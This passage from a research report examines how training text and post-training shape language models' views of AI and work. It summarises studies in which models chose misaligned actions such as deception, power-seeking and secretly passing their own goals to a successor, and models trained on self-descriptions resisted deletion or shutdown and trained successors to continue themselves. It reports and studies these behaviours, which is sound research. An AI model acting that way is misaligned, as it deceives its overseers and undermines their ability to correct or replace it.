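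This need not contradict the results on brands and countries, because the tests measure different things. The stereotype test measures only which of two sentences a model finds more probable, while Parikh and Bladon and Bent asked models for a judgement. Post-training may leave most associations in place but change which ones affect a model's judgements. Tulu's base model fits this explanation, since it had already linked Firefox with advice.

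If economic attitudes behave similarly, a model would learn to associate "AI" with "growth" and "bookkeeper" with "decline" mostly in pretraining, while its readiness to recommend a career on that basis could depend more on post-training. Statements like those BiasLab used about AI-assisted hiring fall somewhere in between, because responding to them requires a judgement, but one that a model might make from association alone.

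Chance can also make models differ. Yahia and colleagues compared ten small models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training text. The models' overall scores on one test spanned 3.9 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance spanned 19.4 points. A preference for AI careers is a similarly narrow trait and could also vary between runs on identical text. Each of Parikh's three series is a single run, so the results don't show how much it varies.

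### What word counts explain

If associations come from pretraining text, counting words in that text might predict a model's preferences. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested this for news outlets. They had 12 models choose between stories that had the same meaning but carried different outlets' names, and used the choices to rank the outlets. They then searched ten pretraining corpora for documents containing both an outlet's name and "journalistic standards", the quality the models had to judge.

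The number of documents in which an outlet appeared with the phrase did not explain its ranking. Fox News appeared with it in many documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it in fewer and ranked high. So models do not simply favour whatever the web mentions most often in connection with quality. The text could still influence the rankings, because many of the documents about Fox News and journalistic standards may be complaints.

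Raw counts also favour anything the web discusses a lot. Suppose that, in a corpus of a million pages, 50,000 mention AI, 10,000 mention nursing and 2,000 contain the phrase "promising career". Of those 2,000 pages, 200 mention AI and 100 mention nursing. Chance alone would produce 100 for AI and 20 for nursing, so the phrase appears with AI twice as often as expected and with nursing five times as often, even though the raw count is higher for AI. Yahia and colleagues' measure corrects for this, which may be part of the reason they found a relationship and Khan and colleagues did not. A count of how often the web praises AI careers would need the same correction, and would also need to separate praise from criticism.

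Other results in the same study suggest that both pretraining and post-training shape these preferences. Models with strong preferences ranked the outlets similarly, which Khan and colleagues suggest may reflect their shared web text. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and Wang and colleagues similarly found that preferences between tasks strengthen with capability. But two models built on the same Llama base ranked sources very differently. Meta had post-trained one, and DeepSeek had trained the other on the outputs of its own reasoning model. Their pretraining was identical, so the difference must come from post-training.

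### Instructions from developers

A developer could also give a model its economic outlook on purpose. OpenAI publishes its intentions in its Model Spec, and Anthropic guides its models with written principles that it calls a constitution. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a major revision in October 2026 that organises the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

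Some of these values concern work and personal decisions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes "doing work people can rely on". A model that learned both might describe its job as doing dependable work for people, and help a school-leaver compare careers rather than push one. The values themselves give no obvious reason to put AI first.

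In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI gives a more openly optimistic motive for having a Spec, its belief that wide access to AI will help people create opportunities and benefit in areas such as education and work. Training that conveyed this belief could produce some of the same enthusiasm as business writing does, and it would be hard to tell from a finished model's answers which of the two had produced it.

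The Spec could also affect how models describe themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". "Assistant" is also a job title that people have written about for decades, so dropping the word might weaken the link with helpful professionals that Lu and colleagues found. This is speculative, and a change in one document may not change the words used in training. An earlier revision, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date to August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A model that followed that heading would be less likely to oversell itself to a manager thinking of replacing staff.

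A specification describes what a developer wants, which may differ from what its models do. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's specification a "north star" that the company keeps adjusting its systems towards. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October text and that it is exploring new training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also objects that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. Advising an undecided student about AI could easily be a difficult case.

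The October revision cannot have caused the results on brands and careers, because Parikh finished collecting answers on 10 October and the newest model in Trabelsi and colleagues' audit dates from July. Earlier versions of the Spec could have influenced OpenAI's models, but the audit found AI prominent in lists from 11 models by nine developers. The Spec could explain that pattern only if other developers adopted similar principles or trained on answers from models that followed it.

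### System prompts and raters

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that system prompts may contribute, since these often identify the model as an AI assistant. That effect can't explain their own lists, because their system prompt specified only the answer format. Parikh's comparison of stages used no system prompt for the chat models. The prompts in consumer products could still strengthen an existing preference.

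Instructions seem to work better when they give a model something to aim for than when they tell it to drop a preference. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved, its odds in favour of China on the "more justifiable" question fell from about 22:1 to about 4:1. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, but this did little and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. When they told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price while choosing between sellers on Amazon, however, it chose the cheapest 70% of the time, up from 48%. A user who asks for careers with secure employment and no relocation may therefore get less AI-heavy advice than one who asks the model not to be biased towards AI.

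Raters remain a plausible influence because they may reward answers that sound ambitious, as Trabelsi and colleagues suggest, and a list headed by machine learning may sound more ambitious than one headed by dental hygiene. Researchers could test this without training a model by showing pairs of career lists to human raters and judge models. The lists in each pair would be equally well written and suit the same person, differing only in whether an AI job or an equally good alternative came first. If raters consistently preferred the AI version, preference optimisation could directly teach models to put AI jobs first. If they were indifferent, Parikh's results suggest that a more general preference could still move AI up the list.

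## What happens when the training text is changed: controlled experiments

Comparing training stages shows when a tendency appears, but not which documents produced it. To find that out, researchers have to train models that differ only in some of their training text. Nobody is known to have done this with text about AI and jobs. In early 2026, Tice and colleagues did it with text about AI safety, so their study is the closest evidence available.

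Researchers wanted to know whether training a language model on text about dangerous AI makes the model more dangerous. Novels, essays and news stories often describe AIs that deceive people or seize power, and a model that draws on these descriptions when it plays the part of an AI may do the same. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the aims of developers and users.

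### Four models with different text about AI

Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They pretrained each version on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained it on another 50 billion. The first version used the ordinary text, and the second used that text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two used the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. These documents described AIs behaving well in one version and badly in the other.

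The team used a blocklist to remove any page that contained a term such as "OpenAI", "large language models" or "HAL 9000", or that combined a word like "robot" with a negative one like "manipulates". The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, which the team replaced with repeats of other pages. The list was deliberately broad, and it caught pages such as a report of a public meeting about the ethics of military AI.

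None of the blocklist's nine categories covers jobs or automation, so its effect on text about work was probably uneven. It could let through a vendor's page about "AI that does the work of ten clerks" if the page avoided technical terms and the names of AI companies, but it would remove an article calling the same software "dangerous" for clerks. The filtered text may therefore have been more favourable to AI at work than the original.

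To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on AI safety literature. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or, secretly, its own. Language models wrote thousands of documents for each of 2,671 questions, in forms such as research papers, news articles and film summaries. Each document describes an AI that faces a similar situation and chooses one of the two actions, and explains the choice. The other 1,503 questions were based on a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect spread beyond the situations in the documents.

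### What the changes did

The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. The last two columns give the results after post-training, with a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Base model, matched questions (%) | Base model, held-out questions (%) | Post-trained, matched questions (%) | Post-trained, held-out questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
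| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Most of it removed | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and the effect was almost as large on the held-out questions. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate by only six points, and the rate did not rise on the held-out questions. The ordinary web text may already have contained so many stories of bad AI that adding more made little difference.

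Removing text had a smaller effect than adding good examples, but it is the only comparison that tests the effect of what people actually write on the web. It suggests that ordinary writing about AI can change how a model acts when told that it is an AI. The size of the change is uncertain, partly because the blocklist removed much more than stories of bad AI, including technical articles on machine learning. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to pick an answer by its position. The researchers averaged over both answer orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score 50%. Some of the gap between 45% and 31% could therefore reflect position bias.

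After post-training, the model trained on extra misbehaviour chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to plenty of bad behaviour may make it easier to suppress in post-training. If the same is true of commerce, a model trained on a lot of AI sales copy might be easier to train to be sceptical of it. Predictions about the finished model based only on the slant of its training text could then be wrong.

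### Adding the documents late

The researchers also tested whether timing matters. They trained further versions that received the documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. Both used about 500 million tokens of documents, against 5.5 billion for the versions that received them throughout. These are the results on the matched questions:

| When the team added the documents | Well-behaved AI: base model (%) | Well-behaved AI: post-trained (%) | Misbehaving AI: base model (%) | Misbehaving AI: post-trained (%) |
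|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9 | 9 | 51 | 21 |
| Midtraining only | 6 | 14 | 67 | 42 |
| Extra stage at the end | 1 | 9 | 74 | 43 |

For the base models, documents added late in training had more effect than early ones, even though there were only a tenth as many. Late documents about misbehaviour also left the finished model worse than the ordinary one, while the same kind of documents spread throughout training did not. So the order of the text can matter more than the amount. Most developers save their most carefully chosen text for the end, and that text is unlikely to include marketing copy. If business writing shapes a model, it probably does so early in training, when it is mixed with everything else and has less effect.

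The added documents slightly reduced the models' general ability. The average score on seven standard tests fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when the team added them. The largest losses were on two reasoning tests, where the model that received the documents throughout dropped 11 points. The team trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

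### How far the result reaches

The questions printed in the paper deal with deception, power-seeking, resisting oversight and similar conduct. A few have business settings, such as an AI that manages an investment portfolio, or one whose operators want to stop it from offering discounts that keep customers loyal, but these also test whether the AI respects its limits. None of the questions concerns hiring, pay or replacing workers, so an AI could pass them all and still advise a firm to dismiss its bookkeepers.

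There is also some evidence that the effect is narrow. On a personality questionnaire, the documents about well-behaved AI lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but the four versions hardly differed on broader traits such as openness and extraversion. Two sets of fictional stories about kind, reliable AIs worked poorly on the main questions. The researchers think this may be because stories are mostly plot and scenery, or because the successful documents closely resembled the test.

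When the researchers presented an early version on the forum LessWrong, the main criticism was about this resemblance, and one commenter guessed that it caused much of the effect. The held-out questions partly answer this objection because they had no corresponding documents. But the same model wrote them, in the same format and about much the same dangers. A stricter test would use questions from a different source and in a different format.

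The models were also small, and the questions were easy. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time, so researchers would learn almost nothing about a leading model from this test. OLMo 3 7B, a similar-sized model with more extensive training, chose it 13% of the time without any of the added documents, not far above the best version in the study. The documents also didn't protect models from the effects of later harmful training. All four versions became broadly misaligned after the team trained them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips.

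In their forum post, Tice and colleagues reported that further training on harmless tasks largely undid the effect of post-training, so that models drifted back towards what they had learned earlier. In the revised paper, they used different added documents and a much longer run of further training, and found no such drift. It is therefore still unclear whether pretraining has a lasting influence on a finished model.

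### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's midtraining experiment used Tice and colleagues' documents, so it is the closest to a repeat of their study. The gaps on the two-choice questions were smaller than in the original. In conversation tests, models trained on documents about either well-behaved or misbehaving AI behaved as well as or better than a model trained without them. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AI did best on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs in areas such as health, law and economics.

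OpenAI suggests that the documents may work by drawing attention to a subject, however the AI in them behaves. Articles that praise AI for replacing clerks and articles that condemn it both teach a model that replacing clerks is an issue. Both might make the finished model more careful about the subject, in which case the amount of discussion on the web would matter more than the balance of praise and blame.

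Baines and colleagues tested whether models follow rules that post-training never demonstrates. Their dispatcher's charter had seven clauses, but post-training included worked examples of only five. Adding training documents about the whole charter raised the rate at which models followed the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in one case and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents showing a dispatcher applying those two clauses with general descriptions of them. Marketing copy about AI mostly consists of general descriptions and seldom shows an AI deciding, step by step, whether a person keeps their job.

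The effect of the charter documents also depended on the type of post-training. They increased how often a model followed the charter by 34 points when it learned the dispatching task from worked examples, but by only 8 when it learned through reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Some models that did write out their reasoning quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheaper crew. A model could similarly recommend redundancies while repeating a vendor's line about "empowering your people" or a trade union's objections.

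Developers have had more favourable results when they made the documents and the post-training agree. Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens of documents discussing the principles the models were meant to follow, then on examples of good conduct. This reduced misaligned behaviour more than the examples alone did, whether there were 1,250 examples or 80,000. According to *Model Spec Midtraining*, a summary of that research, two models can learn different values from identical examples, depending on how the earlier documents explain the behaviour.

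That suggests business writing could also affect a model indirectly, by changing what it learns from post-training. Suppose post-training includes many examples of an assistant automating office work when asked. A model whose earlier training text presented automation as a way to cut staff might learn something different from those examples than a model whose text presented it as a way to relieve staff of drudgery. This could happen even if neither model had learned a stance on workers from the web text alone.

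### Training a model on what it is

Web pages also describe what kind of thing a model is. Hao and Ho tested whether a plain self-description can change a model's preferences. They wrote five accounts of what a model means by "I": its file of parameters, the process currently running, its whole family of models, its goal, or its preferences. For each account, they prepared 1,200 short exchanges in which a user asks about the model's identity and the model answers according to that account. They trained five open-weight models on each account separately, producing 25 new versions.

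The answers covered only what the model is and what would count as its end. A separate model checked that none of them expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement. For example, an answer might define the model as its parameter file, which ends when no copy exists, but could not include the judgement that this would be bad.

The researchers then presented proposals to modify, replace or copy the model, and specified that none would affect the quality of its work. The figures are averages over the five models.

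| What "I" refers to | Increase in refusing to let it end (points) | Accepts replacement by an identical copy (%) | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model (%) | Approves making a copy of itself (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | – | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Parameters | 45 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Running process | 52 | 11 | 5 | 24 |
| Model family | 27 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| Goal | 8 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
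| Preferences | 24 | 84 | 13 | 45 |

The models became protective of whatever they had learned to call "I", and usually less protective of the other four things. A model that identified with its parameters objected to their deletion, but usually accepted being shut down if an identical copy would carry on. A model that identified with the running process objected to both, because either would end that process. The objections match the models' definitions of "I" too closely to be explained by a general rise in stubbornness.

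In another test, the model was building its own successor. In 96% of cases, the original models chose a successor that would follow the human operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in 41% to 46% of cases, and they often trained the successor as a continuation of themselves.

In these scenarios, one AI replaces another, so the results don't show how a model would treat a human worker. But the method could easily cover economic roles. Researchers could train three versions of a model, each on a different statement about itself: that it is a tool used by an employee, that it is a member of staff, or that it does a job a person used to do. If the versions then made different decisions about whom to give work to, a purely factual description of an AI product would have affected how the model treats workers.

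This would still test only part of how web pages affect a model's advice. Hao and Ho's exchanges were direct answers to identity questions, which are more like post-training data than the third-person copy on a vendor's website. All the results come from one training run per version and measure choices between listed options. Nobody knows whether the preferences would persist after more training.

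### Removing text, adding text or relying on post-training

To prevent a model from learning a slanted account of AI and work, a developer could remove training text, add text or rely on post-training. In Tice and colleagues' finished models, removing text cut misaligned choices from 34% to 28%, and adding good examples cut them to 9%. Doing both cut them to 7%, so removal contributed little beyond the good examples.

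Removing text about AI and jobs would also remove knowledge that users need. If a student asks whether to become a translator, an assistant trained without text about machine translation could only describe the profession as it used to be. Tice and colleagues made a similar point on the forum. They did not expect to recommend filtering out text about AI, because models would understand the subject less well and give policymakers and the public worse advice.

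Removing commercial text in general would discard more useful information. Ordinary quality filters already remove much of it, but what remains includes prices, product details and firms' accounts of how they organise work. Job advertisements are promotional too, and they are among the few places where employers state what they pay and which skills they want. Tice and colleagues' filtered model scored almost the same as the ordinary one on standard tests (48% against 49%). But those tests covered subjects like arithmetic, general knowledge and following instructions, so they would not have revealed a gap in what the model knew about the labour market.

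A model trained without text on a subject isn't necessarily neutral about it, either. The filtered model's answers to the personality questions were closer to random guessing, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave. Something else then determines the answer. Another commenter on the forum pointed out that a filter would remove much of the information about whether people consider an AI's action good or bad. A model trained without any complaints about hiring software might give a manager no reason to hesitate before buying it.

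Leaving everything to post-training takes the least work, and Baines and colleagues' results suggest that post-training usually overrides earlier documents when the two conflict. But post-training can also introduce preferences that nobody chose, as it did with the pesto and running shoes in Parikh's experiments. A developer who wants balanced careers advice would therefore have to check post-training whether or not the web text was changed. Adding documents seems most useful for reinforcing what post-training already teaches.

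### Who would write the added text

A developer who adds training text has to decide what it says. This was fairly easy for Tice and colleagues, since almost everyone agrees that an AI should not deceive its operators. There is no such agreement about whether a firm should replace its call-centre staff with AI. A developer could add documents in which AI supports workers and never replaces them, but this would poorly prepare the model to help a user whose employer is about to replace staff with AI.

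Developers would also have a financial interest in the answer, because they sell the software. A set of documents presenting AI as a helpful colleague could be sincere and still help sales. Geodesic Research, the group behind Tice and colleagues' study, says that leading laboratories now use such techniques in production. The group paid about $500 to generate roughly a billion tokens of documents, so a company could cheaply give its models an account of AI's place in the economy. Users would have no way of knowing unless the company published the documents.

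One safer approach would be to add documents that demonstrate methods instead of stating conclusions. They could show an adviser checking recorded wages, distinguishing exposure to AI from job loss, and asking what a person wants from work. Writing them would still involve choices, such as which forecasts to treat as credible, but an outsider could check the reasoning. Publishing them beforehand would also let unions, employers and careers services object before the model is trained.

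*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an attempt to use the method outside AI safety, to teach models compassion for animals, a subject on which people disagree widely. It compared question-and-answer pairs with documents resembling institutional reports and policy papers. The hypothesis was that the documents would produce values that carry over better to new situations. Consultancies publish similar reports about AI and work.

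### The missing experiment

An experiment on AI and jobs could start with one open base model and make several copies of it. Each copy would receive further training on the same amount of text, differing only in how it covers AI at work:

| Version | Text about AI and jobs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | Product pages, press releases and articles that favour replacing or speeding up staff | Tests the effect of business enthusiasm |
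| Critical | Documents on the same firms and tools that stress failures and harm to staff | Tests the opposite slant |
| Neutral | The same facts without praise or blame | Separates slant from attention to the subject |
| None | Unrelated text of the same length | Shows what the model does without added coverage |

The neutral version is necessary because of OpenAI's result. If the promotional and critical versions both shifted the model's advice in the same direction, researchers without a neutral version could mistake the effect of attention to the subject for persuasion. All three versions should also contain the same facts. If only the promotional set mentioned that a tool halves the time spent on invoices, a difference in advice might come from that fact rather than from the slant.

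Even a model given no added text on the subject will have learned about it from the web, through its base model. A second, smaller experiment could pretrain models from scratch, with and without existing pages on AI and jobs. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models took about 20,000 hours of processor time and cost $35,000. At that price, three runs of each version would cost about $210,000, which a large research group could afford. Repeated runs are important because Yahia and colleagues found that narrow traits can vary widely between models trained on the same text.

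The documents should cover only some occupations, such as bookkeeping and translation, and the tests should also include others, such as paralegal work and radiography. An effect limited to the occupations in the documents would suggest that the model had learned particular claims, while an effect that extended to the others would suggest a general attitude. The documents' share of the training tokens should also vary, perhaps from 0.01% to 1%, because nobody knows how much real training text concerns AI and jobs, and 1% may be far too much.

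All three outcomes need tests that work on both base models and finished assistants. For self-description, researchers could count how often completions of "This AI assistant is designed to" describe the assistant as a tool, a colleague or a substitute for staff. For attitudes to workers, they could use Collins and colleagues' manager task, including a version adapted to layoffs. For career advice, they could ask for lists of careers, both with and without specifying the "best right now", and repeat the salary test with swapped job titles.

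Each copy would then go through identical post-training and take the same tests again. If $P_s$ is the promotional version's score at stage $s$ and $C_s$ is the critical version's, the share of the difference that survives is

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}} - C_{\text{before}}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that post-training left the difference intact, and 0 means that it removed the difference. For Tice and colleagues' two sets of documents, the ratio is about 0.28 when the team added them throughout training and 0.46 when it added them in the extra stage at the end. These figures are rough because the prompts before and after post-training were different. The ratio is also meaningless if the two versions hardly differ before post-training, so in that case researchers should report the differences before and after it separately.

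The experiments should test more than one form of post-training. One could use ordinary examples that never mention staffing, another could include a small share of examples that favour workers or employers, and a third could add reinforcement learning. If the slant disappeared in all three, web text would be an unlikely source of the attitudes in finished models. If it survived the first but not the others, web text's influence on finished models would depend on what each company does after pretraining, which outsiders usually can't see.
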